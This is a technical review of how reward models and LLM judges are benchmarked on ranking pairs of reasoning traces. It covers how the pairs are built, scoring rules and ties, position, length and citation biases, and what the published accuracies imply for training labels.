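The reward model scored the reference above the flawed trace in 99.15% of 1,887 pairs from 299 groups kept out of training, and it ranked the reference first in 96.32% of those groups. Its accuracy was lowest on arithmetic slips, at 97.79%.

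These figures may overstate how well the model judges reasoning in general. The test problems were new to it, but the same procedure produced the flawed traces for both training and testing. The reward model could have learned to recognise the editing model's phrasing as well as the faults, and Han, Shi and colleagues do not claim that its accuracy extends far beyond this kind of data. Length explains little of the result. The flawed traces average 79 words and the references 50, but without the filler traces, which average 235 words, the flawed traces average about 51.

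Most of these traces are also only around 50 words long, much shorter than those that reasoning models now write. And it isn't clear that an editor's mistakes resemble a policy's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) separately tests errors from an automatic injector and errors that a fine-tuned model makes while solving problems. Training on injected errors did not teach models to correct themselves. Correcting an error is a different task from judging a pair, but the result is a reason not to assume that skill with inserted errors carries over to natural ones.

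### Traces by different authors

Researchers can avoid inserted errors by collecting complete solutions from different sources, but the correct and incorrect solutions can then differ in style too. This happened in the mathematics section of RewardBench, an early benchmark for text-only reward models. *AceMath* (2024) explains that the section pairs a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one written by GPT-4. The human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed. A short program could even separate the two without doing any mathematics because, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out, the correct solutions put the answer in a box, while the incorrect ones put it after the heading "# Answer".

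Reward models scored above 95% on these pairs. A later benchmark, RewardMATH, replaced the human solutions with GPT-4 rewrites and compared each one with nine incorrect solutions written by language models. Most reward models scored about 30% or less on this benchmark.

Part of that fall comes from the new format. Random guessing is right 10% of the time with ten candidates, compared with 50% with two. A judge that is right in 90% of pairwise comparisons would rank the correct solution above all nine wrong ones only about 39% of the time, if its errors were independent. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoids this by picking one of the nine wrong solutions at random, so each item is a pair again.

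*Multimodal RewardBench* also takes the two responses in some of its pairs from different sources. For image captions and general instructions, two models drawn at random from a pool of six write the responses, and three human annotators assess them. The pool ranged from GPT-4o to the much smaller Molmo-7B, so a reward model could often pick the preferred response by recognising the stronger model's style. In 300 of the coding pairs, the chosen response is the dataset's own LaTeX code and the rejected one is a model's failed attempt to reproduce it, which leaves the same kind of shortcut as in RewardBench.

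Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, control length directly. For their 318 reasoning pairs, they collected responses from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paired two only if their word counts differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o drafted the labels, and the researchers checked them. A right answer ranks above a wrong one, and if both are right, the response with the more complete and logical reasoning ranks higher, so some pairs require comparing two correct solutions. Style can still reveal which model wrote a response, and GPT-4o helped to label some of its own responses.

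The other 932 pairs in VL-RewardBench come from existing preference datasets. Four small models each judged every candidate pair three times, and the researchers kept the 3,785 pairs that every model got wrong in most of its attempts. This selects difficult pairs but also mislabelled ones, because a good judge appears to fail when the label is wrong. Human reviewers then removed about three-quarters of these pairs for problems such as wrong labels, ambiguous comparisons and poor images. Accuracy on the remaining pairs can't be used to estimate how often a judge would be wrong on an ordinary batch of training pairs, because the selection left out the easy ones.

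*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge five candidate solutions to each question. Four vision-language models each write three solutions, and the researchers take one from each model and add the dataset's reference solution. The judge scores every candidate. Best-of-N selection picks the candidate with the highest score. Majority voting adds the scores of candidates that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

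| Judge | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 40.9 | 40.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.2 | 50.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.6 | 69.8 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.2 | 69.6 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 62.2 | 51.2 |

GPT-4o scored 71.2 across the whole benchmark, which also tests whether judges can find every error and choose the next step of a solution. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 65.4, and the random baseline scored 31.8.

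In the best-of-N test, Qwen2-VL-7B almost matched GPT-4o at choosing a solution, although it was worse than random at finding the first wrong step. The reference solution may explain this, because it is always present, always right and the only candidate that none of the four models wrote. A judge that favoured its style could succeed without checking anything. Favouring that style would help less in majority voting, where several candidates with the same wrong answer can outweigh the reference. Qwen2-VL-7B's score there was almost 35 points lower, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

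Pools with several authors resemble some training data, such as the Chinese preference dataset COIG-P, which drew its responses from 15 models. These pools are less like the pairs a developer gets by sampling from a single policy.

### Two attempts by the same model

Sampling both traces from one model removes most differences of authorship. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) sampled several GPT-4o responses to each question in a difficult set. They discarded questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and paired a right response with a wrong one for each of the rest. They chose not to mix models, partly because a weaker model's mistakes might be too obvious and partly because judges tend to favour text from their own model.

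The answer checkers sometimes rejected a correct response because of its format, so a judge could have succeeded by noticing the formatting. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the answers too, and removed responses when the two checks disagreed. This left 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), researchers addressed the same problem by checking every mathematics item by hand.

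A model's own pairs can be unusually hard for it to judge, since they come from questions that it answers inconsistently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of the GPT-4o pairs correctly but only 44.8% of a second set that it had written itself. The benchmark counts a verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders, so a judge that guessed afresh each time would score about 25%. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, which suggests that Claude's pairs were harder in general. That may account for part of Claude's drop. In self-rewarding training, where the policy grades its own traces, testing it on another model's pairs could therefore overestimate how well it will judge.

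Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, use the same basic method in the correctness section of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They object to inserted errors because real mistakes may look different and occur in different places. Instead, they had four models answer questions from five existing benchmarks, with 32 responses to each question. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions, and answers to all five can be checked automatically.

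Frick and colleagues discarded most questions that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. The lower limit is meant to exclude lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. They then drew five pairs, each with one right and one wrong response, from each remaining set of 32 responses. The full collection has 2,555 sets, which gives 12,775 pairs. They note that choosing among 32 responses moves a model's output about as far from its starting point as a typical reinforcement-learning run does.

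These pairs are probably the closest to those a developer gets by sampling traces from a policy and sorting them with an answer checker. They also have the same weakness, because a trace can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Multimodal RewardBench* also builds its knowledge and mathematics pairs from a right and a wrong response among ten attempts by one model, but then has experts read the steps of the right one. The experts found flawed reasoning so often that the researchers discarded 40% of the pairs.

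That figure comes from vision-language models of 2024, and many of the questions were multiple choice, which makes lucky answers more likely. Current models may well do better, but the figure still suggests that a benchmark labelled only by final answers can mark a judge wrong for rejecting a trace with flawed reasoning. Expert review makes the labels more trustworthy but the pairs less like training data, because few developers could afford to have their training data checked by experts at $250 an hour. Annotators were unanimous about correctness only 61% of the time, which rose to 75% after they received clearer instructions.

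A larger problem is that these benchmarks exclude the cases where a judge is most useful. Those are the cases an answer checker can't decide, so they have no automatic label. The redundant traces in VLRMBench and some of the pairs in VL-RewardBench do compare two right answers, but the VLRMBench comparisons depend on edits, and those in VL-RewardBench depend on the opinions of a few reviewers.

### Testing for shortcuts

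Even two attempts by one model can differ systematically in length. The PPE results include a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently ranks responses by length alone. It scored 50% on mathematics, so length did not help there. It scored 31% on coding, so the opposite rule would score about 69%. Only one of the 15 other judges in the comparison scored higher.

*RM-Bench* (2024) comes close to removing this difference. It also pairs right and wrong GPT-4o solutions, and in mathematics the plain versions average 319 and 321 tokens (the short units of text that models process). It adds longer and more heavily formatted versions of both, so researchers can set a plain right solution against an elaborate wrong one and test whether this changes the judge's ranking.

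Another test is to train a simple classifier on style and see how well it separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether responses suit individual users, neither of two such classifiers exceeded 65%. This suggests that style isn't decisive, though both did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper also reports that the reward models' preferences persisted after the responses were paraphrased.

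*UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for surface giveaways. In one part of RewardBench 2, nine of the ten strongest signals were features other than words, mainly the length and formatting of the rejected responses. In the safety part, apologetic refusals were strongly associated with one label, with an odds ratio of 161 (1 would mean no association). In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. The researchers acknowledge that this could mean either that the pairs have no surface giveaway or that the method could not describe it.

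## How often do reward models pick the better trace?

How often a reward model picks the better trace depends largely on where the two traces come from. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong general-purpose model from 2025, picked the better trace at least 92% of the time when the worse one contained an inserted flaw. When one model wrote both traces and the mistakes were its own rather than inserted, Gemini was right only 70% to 74% of the time. Many published accuracies are lower than this, but some benchmarks count ties as errors, which understates how well a judge can tell traces apart.

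### VLRMBench in early 2025

Ruan and colleagues tested 26 general-purpose vision-language models on the 2,986 triplets of the multi-solution judgment (MJ) task. The table below shows results for six of them. The last column gives each model's score on another VLRMBench task, in which the model marks which steps of a trace are wrong. That score is a weighted F1 out of 100, which falls when a model misses errors or reports errors that aren't there.

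| Judge | MJ accuracy | Finding wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6% | 72.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.4% | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 58.4% | 73.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.2% | 69.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 10.5% | 28.3 |

These models are now well out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Oddly, InternVL2.5-8B beat GPT-4o at MJ, although it was only half as good at finding wrong steps. It also beat the much larger InternVL2.5-78B, which scored 48.6% on MJ but 62.1 on finding wrong steps. MJ accuracy must therefore depend on something besides the ability to find wrong steps.

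The scoring rule, which counts a tie as a failure, is a likely cause. A judge can still pass after a tie in one order, because the scores from both orders are added. For example, if it gives both traces a 9 in one order, then gives the better trace a 9 and the worse one an 8 in the other, the totals are 18 and 17 and it passes.

In the judging prompt, published in their supplement, Ruan and colleagues request scores from 0 to 10 and don't forbid ties. The prompt reserves a 10 for a response that is "exceptionally well-reasoned, accurate, and directly addresses the question" and doesn't mention brevity. Yet in a third of the triplets, the only fault in the worse trace is redundancy. A judge that caught every inserted error but rated the redundant traces equal to the better ones would score about 67%. Only one of the 26 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored higher.

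### What guessing would score

Let t be the share of pairs on which a judge gives equal totals. If it can't tell the traces apart and is right on half of the remaining pairs, its expected accuracy is:

(1 − t) / 2

A judge that drew every score at random from the whole numbers 0 to 10 would tie on about 6% of pairs and score about 47%. If it drew only 8s and 9s, equally often, it would tie on 37.5% of pairs and score about 31%. A judge that gave everything a 9 would tie on every pair and score zero.

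Qwen2-VL-2B's 10.5% therefore needn't mean that it preferred the worse traces. It could have tied on 79% of pairs and picked the better trace in half of the rest, which would show no preference. Replies without usable scores may also have lowered its accuracy. In a test without ties, a developer could turn a model with 10.5% accuracy into an excellent judge by reversing its verdicts, but that might not help here.

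Ruan and colleagues describe MJ as a simple binary classification task, along with a second task in which the model reads the first few steps of a trace and predicts whether the answer will be right. They conclude that open models score around 50% on the two tasks, "similar to random guessing", and that closed models score only 14.8 points better than guessing. Guessing would score 50% on the second task, which has a yes-or-no answer, but that baseline doesn't apply to MJ because a judge can also return a tie.

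Averaging the two tasks hides how poorly the smaller models did on MJ. The 11 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 29.3% on MJ and 64.7% on prediction. Neither score is close to 50%, but their weighted average is 45.2%, which looks like guessing. If the closed models often tied, their 57.0% average on MJ was further above chance than it appears.

Because of the same ambiguity, the flip rate (the share of training pairs labelled the wrong way round) can't be calculated from the table. GPT-4o's accuracy was 58.4%, so it failed on 41.6% of the triplets. If it never tied, a developer using its verdicts would get 41.6% of the labels wrong. If it tied on 30% of the triplets and the developer discarded those, 11.6% of the original pairs would be reversed out of the 70% that remained, a flip rate of about 17%.

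### Order, voting and ignored instructions

Ruan and colleagues also scored four models separately on each order of the traces. The last column below gives the main result, which uses the totals from both orders.

| Judge | Better trace first | Better trace second | Both orders added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.2% | 43.1% | 58.4% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.7% | 21.4% | 31.9% |
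| Llama 3.2-11B | 52.8% | 8.4% | 23.9% |

Llama 3.2-11B mostly favoured whichever trace came first. On average, it gave the better trace 8.6 when it came first and 5.6 when it came second, and gave the worse trace 8.3 and 4.8 in the same positions. For the other three models, adding each trace's scores from the two orders was more accurate than using either order alone. Frequent ties would produce this pattern, because a preference in one order can break a tie in the other.

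The average scores also suggest many ties. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the better traces an average total of 18.0 and the worse ones 17.0, yet it passed only 31.9% of the triplets. If it had used whole-number scores and never tied, it would have scored the worse trace at least one point higher in the other 68.1%. To produce those averages, the better trace would then have to win by more than five points on average in the triplets the model passed. That is possible, but frequent ties are a simpler explanation.

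In another test, Ruan and colleagues sampled several judgments of each pair and combined them by voting. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose by 12.4 points as the number of votes increased, and with nine votes it was 4.8 points behind GPT-4o. The chart covers three to nine votes and its accuracy axis starts at 50%, so even three votes probably put the small model well above its original 31.9%. Voting can average out random mistakes, but it can also break ties, which could raise accuracy sharply even if the judge's preferences are weak.

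QVQ-72B-preview scored 49.2%, even though Ruan and colleagues made the triplets from traces it had written. It often ignored the instruction to judge a trace and solved the problem instead. In a step-marking example from the supplement, the question asks which slice of a pie chart is largest. The correct answer is purple, at 32%, but the edited trace puts purple at 26% and concludes that blue is largest. QVQ was supposed to list the wrong steps, but it wrote a long answer to the original question and chose blue. Its accuracy on the yes-or-no prediction task was 38.4%, worse than random guessing, which suggests that many of its replies on that task were also unusable. Its MJ score may therefore reflect how well it followed instructions more than how well it could compare traces.

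### Averages on newer tests

The more recent results come from other benchmarks. The next table gives average accuracies on VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, taken from *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The last two judges in the table are specialised reward models, and the last is Yang, Ma and colleagues' own. The figures for R1-Reward come from its developers.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
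|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.1% | 79.0% |
| R1-Reward (7B) | 71.4% | 82.2% |
| Molmo2-4B reward model | 82.2% | 73.2% |

Judges have improved somewhat since *Multimodal RewardBench* appeared in February 2025, when the best reached only 72%. A judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on the other. Among the four general-purpose models, GPT-5 ranks first on VL-RewardBench but last on Multimodal RewardBench, where it trails Gemini by more than 17 points.

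Yang and colleagues also built a benchmark in which the judge chooses the best of four responses, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-5 scored 87.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next among the general-purpose models with 72.9%. However, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini were two of the eight models that wrote the responses. GPT-5 may have been the best judge, or it may have favoured its own answers when human annotators also preferred them. Only a third of the 240 questions involve visual reasoning.

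Most of the pairs in VL-RewardBench don't compare reasoning either. About a quarter test reasoning and about 60% test hallucination. *BaseReward* (2025) explains that researchers report both overall accuracy, which weights every pair equally, and macro accuracy, which weights every category equally. The choice of average can change the apparent gap between two judges, as it does for two 7-billion-parameter reward models in results from *Learning What Matters* (2026).

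| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL Reward | 65.8% | 79.8% | 60.9% | 73.0% | 68.8% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 80.1% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 66.2% | 68.6% |

Skywork leads by almost seven points on overall accuracy but only 0.2 on macro accuracy. The two models score almost the same on reasoning, and neither is especially good. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, got 70.5% on reasoning, although its macro accuracy was only 62.4%. A developer who chose Skywork over GPT-4o for its higher average would have got a worse judge of reasoning, at least on these pairs.

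*Rationale Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with its reward model scoring 75.2% overall and 93.1% on hallucination pairs. Since these pairs make up most of the benchmark, the model must have done much worse on the rest.

On Multimodal RewardBench, the older general-purpose judges scored lower on reasoning than they did on average. *Self-Improving VLM Judges* reports that GPT-4o scored 64.9% on reasoning against an average of 71.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% against 72.1%. In the original tests, Llama 3.2-90B scored 56.3% on mathematics and 53.1% on coding, not far above chance. These figures don't show how well GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro judge reasoning, and Yang and colleagues report only averages for those two models.

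### How much to trust a few points

Scores on VL-RewardBench can be hard to compare because it includes samples from RLAIF-V and POVID, two datasets that developers also use to train reward models. A high score could therefore partly reflect memorisation. To prevent this, *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* removes the overlapping questions before training its judges.

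Yang and colleagues report results for two Molmo2-4B reward models that score several responses at once. One got 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, while the other, from a comparison of scoring methods, got 62.1%. On Multimodal RewardBench, they were almost level, at 73.2% and 73.8%. Differences in training could explain the 20-point gap on VL-RewardBench, whether or not overlap played a part. Either way, 82.2% is not a reliable general measure of how well this kind of model judges.

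Smaller gaps between judges may be due to chance. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small scoring layer on top of a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model, leaving the model unchanged. The resulting judge beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, a gap of 3.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. On two other benchmarks, the differences were too small to tell which judge was better. Li and colleagues estimate that this would take 13 times as many pairs on Multimodal RewardBench and 3.5 times as many on the reasoning part of its successor.

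Judges with the same average score can also be good at different things. Li and colleagues trained two smaller scoring layers on separate halves of the same collection of altered image captions. The two did about equally well on the benchmark overall but differed by 6.4 points when judging hallucinations. A developer who needs a judge for reasoning traces should therefore look at results on reasoning pairs, even if having fewer pairs makes those results less precise.

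### Reasoning on Multimodal RewardBench 2

Multimodal RewardBench 2 has four parts with 1,000 pairs each. One covers reasoning, and the others cover generated images, edited images and responses that mix text with images. The figures below are from *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026). MJ1 is a judge model unrelated to the MJ task.

| Judge | Reasoning | Average of four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 76.3% |
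| MJ1 | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 59.7% |

General-purpose judges have become much better at ranking these pairs. GPT-4o was barely better than chance, while Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, picked the better trace almost four times out of five. The gap of almost 28 points is much larger than the gap between their average scores. GPT-4o's results are therefore a poor guide to how well today's judges can compare reasoning.

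MJ1 has the highest average but comes second to Gemini on reasoning. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 78% is about 1.3 points, so Gemini's 3.1-point lead on reasoning is suggestive but not conclusive. MJ1's 0.7-point lead on the average is too small to mean much.

Still, MJ1 did well for its size. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. Before scoring, it describes the images, lists the claims in each response and checks those claims against its descriptions. It then compares the responses on criteria such as accuracy and reasoning quality, and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The two scores must differ, which avoids the tie problem in VLRMBench.

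Before training, the model Kumar and colleagues used to build MJ1 scored 57.3% on reasoning. In a separate test on 500 reasoning pairs, prompting the untrained model to follow the new procedure raised its accuracy only from 53.4% to 55.1%. Most of MJ1's improvement therefore seems to come from training rather than the prompt.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether a judge could succeed without looking at the images. They gave the untrained model pairs from the reasoning and image-editing parts, with either a grey square or an image from another problem. Accuracy fell towards chance in both cases. This suggests that the text alone isn't enough to identify the better response, though a stronger judge might find clues that this model missed.

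### Natural mistakes are harder

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models* introduces M-JudgeBench, which sorts 3,712 pairs of traces into ten groups by how the pairs arose. Four groups pair a trace that has the right answer with one that has a wrong answer, and the two traces are either both short or both long. In two of these groups, one model wrote both traces, and in the other two, different models wrote them. Three more groups contain traces with inserted flaws that leave the right answer in place.

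| Pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 (thinking) | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short traces, same model | 73.6% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 57.7% |
| Short traces, different models | 87.2% | 67.7% | 63.6% | 80.8% |
| Long traces, same model | 70.0% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.8% |
| Long traces, different models | 72.5% | 62.6% | 57.4% | 61.9% |
| Inserted visual error | 99.2% | 96.8% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
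| Inserted logical error | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 95.4% |
| Inserted minor slip | 92.5% | 82.1% | 70.2% | 76.6% |
| All ten groups | 64.8% | 56.6% | 49.6% | 50.8% |

The same-model pairs most closely resemble those a developer gets by sampling from a policy, and most judges did poorly on them. GPT-5 did about as badly as the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly better but still chose the wrong trace in more than a quarter of these pairs. Because the judge has to pick one trace, its error rate is also the flip rate its verdicts would produce on such pairs, provided the benchmark's labels, which come from the final answers, are right.

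The gap between natural mistakes and inserted flaws may reflect question difficulty as well as the editing. The inserted flaws are in answers to easy questions, whereas the natural mistakes come from questions that a model sometimes got wrong, and a judge may know less about these harder questions. Still, a developer can't take 97% on inserted logical errors as an estimate of accuracy on ordinary training pairs.

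The better trace was often easier to pick when the two traces came from different models. For short traces, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 57.7% to 80.8%. Differences in style could have helped. The gain was much smaller for long traces, at about three points.

The figures for all ten groups are hard to interpret because about a quarter of the pairs compare a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", with a full but wrong solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the bare answer only 23.3% of the time, and GPT-4o 4.4%. These pairs test whether a judge can reject an impressive but wrong argument, but only one of the two responses contains a reasoning trace. Leaving them out would raise Gemini's overall accuracy from 64.8% to about 79%, and GPT-5's from 56.6% to about 69%.

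The test may also have lowered some judges' scores, because the general-purpose models had to give a verdict without writing out their reasoning. The thinking version of GPT-5 could still reason internally, however. Some of these models might do better with a procedure like MJ1's.

M-JudgeBench gives another reason not to rely on the VL-RewardBench average. It reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on about 142,000 public preference pairs, after removing the overlapping questions, raised the model's VL-RewardBench accuracy from 63.9% to 77.2%. On the four groups of M-JudgeBench pairs with similar types of trace, accuracy rose only from 63.6% to 64.6%. The training evidently taught the model something that helps on VL-RewardBench but hardly helps it tell right reasoning from wrong.

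### Text-only traces and newer models

The JudgeBench accuracies given earlier for text-only traces come from 2024 models, and they are hard to compare with most of the figures above because JudgeBench has a stricter rule on order. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Many Voices, One Reward* (July 2026) compared judging methods on JudgeBench, RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations, with open models including Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-oss-120B. Those models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so such comparisons are more useful for choosing a method than for estimating the best accuracy now possible.

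The multimodal results have a similar gap. Their newest general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Pro, is about a year old and appears only in the Multimodal RewardBench 2 results. It beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost 13 points on reasoning there, so current models would probably also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's 70% to 74% on same-model pairs. The size of that improvement is harder to guess, because a stronger policy's mistakes may also be harder to spot.

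## What misleads a judge that compares two traces?

A judge can prefer the worse trace because it misses a mistake, or because something irrelevant sways it, such as which trace came first. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call a missed mistake an error and an irrelevant influence a bias. A more accurate judge isn't necessarily less biased. Two of the scalar reward models they tested were 83.1% and 83.0% accurate on ordinary pairs. When the researchers added irrelevant cues, one model reversed 23.3% of its correct choices and the other 11.4%.

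### Position

The standard test for position bias is to show a judge the same two responses in both orders. But judges sometimes change their verdict even when the same prompt is repeated, so *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) subtracts the rate at which that happens. If swapping the responses changes 10 verdicts in 100 and repeating the prompt changes 2, the position effect is 8 percentage points.

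On 439 pairs, five language models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had position effects of at most 6 points. Two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had effects of 37 and 21 points. Position therefore now seems to be a minor problem for current general-purpose judges. It is still a problem for typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without generating text. All eight tested had a position bias, the largest 24 points, despite an instruction to ignore the order.

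These models matter because they are cheap. One of them, Jev, costs about $0.04 per thousand judgments, compared with $7.28 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so labelling 300,000 pairs would cost $12 with Jev and about $2,200 with Claude.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the comparison in both orders. With a typed decision model, a developer can then average the two probabilities. If a trace gets 0.70 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, its average is 0.55. This removes the position bias entirely, because each trace appears once in each position. It doubles the number of comparisons, and in these tests it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. But averaging can't make a judge better at distinguishing the traces. A judge that always gives the first trace 0.9 averages 0.5 for both.

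Judges that give only a verdict have no probabilities to average. Ruan and colleagues added up the scores from both orders of the traces in VLRMBench, while *The Weakest Link* counts a win only if the judge picks the same trace both times. This stricter rule treats every inconsistent verdict as a tie, so a developer who discards ties will sometimes run two judgments and get no training pair.

### Length and confident wording

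To test the effect of other surface features, Zhou and colleagues took pairs that people had already ranked and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite them. In the length test, for example, it lengthened the worse response and shortened the better one, with the content meant to stay the same. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked that the better response was still better. The table shows how many of each judge's originally correct choices became wrong. The position column shows the effect of moving the better response from first place to second. The last two judges are scalar reward models, which read one response at a time, so position doesn't apply to them.

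| Judge | Length | Confident wording | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 11.6% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 17.7% | 45.8% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2% | 68.4% | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 7.0% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 20.7% | – |

Confident wording misled most of these judges less often than length did. The exception is Prometheus, a small model fine-tuned for judging. All these judges are now dated, and the pairs come from general preference data rather than reasoning traces.

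Newer judges may penalise length rather than reward it. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two responses and found that all five of their 2026 language models switched to the other response often enough to count as biased. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. Whether penalising padding is a bias depends on the criterion. In VLRMBench, a trace with redundant material is supposed to lose. But if the developer cares mainly about correctness, a judge that penalises padding could reject a sound trace for being long-winded.

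Developers can match the lengths of the two traces before judging them, as Li, Wei and colleagues did for VL-RewardBench, but this rules out pairs whose lengths differ too much. Hard problems probably lose the most pairs, since their solutions tend to vary more in length, and a correct solution may be longer because it includes a step that the other one skips.

Another option is to train the judge to resist these cues. Zhou and colleagues generated extra rejected responses that contained mistakes but had an attractive surface feature, and trained judges to rank the good response above them. The share of correct choices that the cues reversed fell from 33.3% to 12.2% for a scalar reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 31.2% to 9.3% for one built on Llama-3.1-8B. Their accuracy on JudgeBench, the benchmark of paired GPT-4o responses, fell by 2.6 and 4.0 points respectively. With only 350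 pairs, either drop could be chance, but a judge that writes out its verdicts also lost 3.7 points after similar training.

The improvement may also overstate how robust the judge is. The Qwen-based reward model got 75.5% of the original pairs right but 80.5% of the pairs with added cues. If it were ignoring the cues, the two figures should be about the same. In most of these tests the cue is on the worse response, so a judge that has learned to penalise confident or elaborate writing would score well, but it would do badly when the better trace was the confident one. Lukassen and colleagues make the same criticism of CALM, an earlier benchmark whose data they used, and recommend putting each cue on both responses in turn.

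In their own results, rewriting the better response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may be reasonable, since an emotional rewrite can also make an explanation less clear. Few reasoning traces have an angry tone, but the result suggests that high accuracy on clean pairs can depend heavily on style.

### Citations and the cost of ties

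Citations can raise or lower a judge's accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues added invented references to responses and found that typed decision models tended to penalise those responses. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the reference was on the worse response and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. Some of the references were implausible, so penalising them may have been sensible.

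Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, got the opposite result with citations that added no false information. They took answers to questions that require combining facts from several documents, and made a second version of each with source titles, citation markers and similar material. The substance was the same, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half the time. Extra length didn't explain the effect, since adding source labels alone had more influence than adding the same amount of ordinary text.

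A judge can be told to ignore citations and allowed to declare a tie. Zhao and colleagues tried five increasingly strict prompts, from a simple request for a preference to an instruction to declare a tie unless the responses clearly differed in correctness. The stricter prompts stopped judges from choosing worse responses because of their citations, but also made them miss real differences in reasoning.

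To measure this, the researchers built 100 pairs of responses that all gave the right answer. In each pair, one response was complete, and the other had citations but omitted or weakened a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the complete response in 91 of the pairs. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the complete response every time. With the second-strictest prompt, which told judges to put correctness first, Claude's rate fell to 71.5% and DeepSeek's to 79.0%, and nearly all the other verdicts were ties. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the complete response only 2% of the time.

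If a developer discards ties under the stricter prompts, the training set will lose many of the pairs that teach a policy to include every step. A developer who checked only right-against-wrong pairs would miss this loss and conclude that the new prompt had removed the bias without doing harm, because all three judges still got at least 93% of those pairs correct.

Some ties are desirable. On another 100 pairs, the only difference was that one response was a little more specific, and people mostly called those ties too. With the two middle-to-strict prompts, the judges tied on 96% to 100% of them. Zhao and colleagues call a tie calibrated when people also find the difference too small to decide on. A tie rate is therefore of little use for evaluating a judge without human verdicts on the same pairs.

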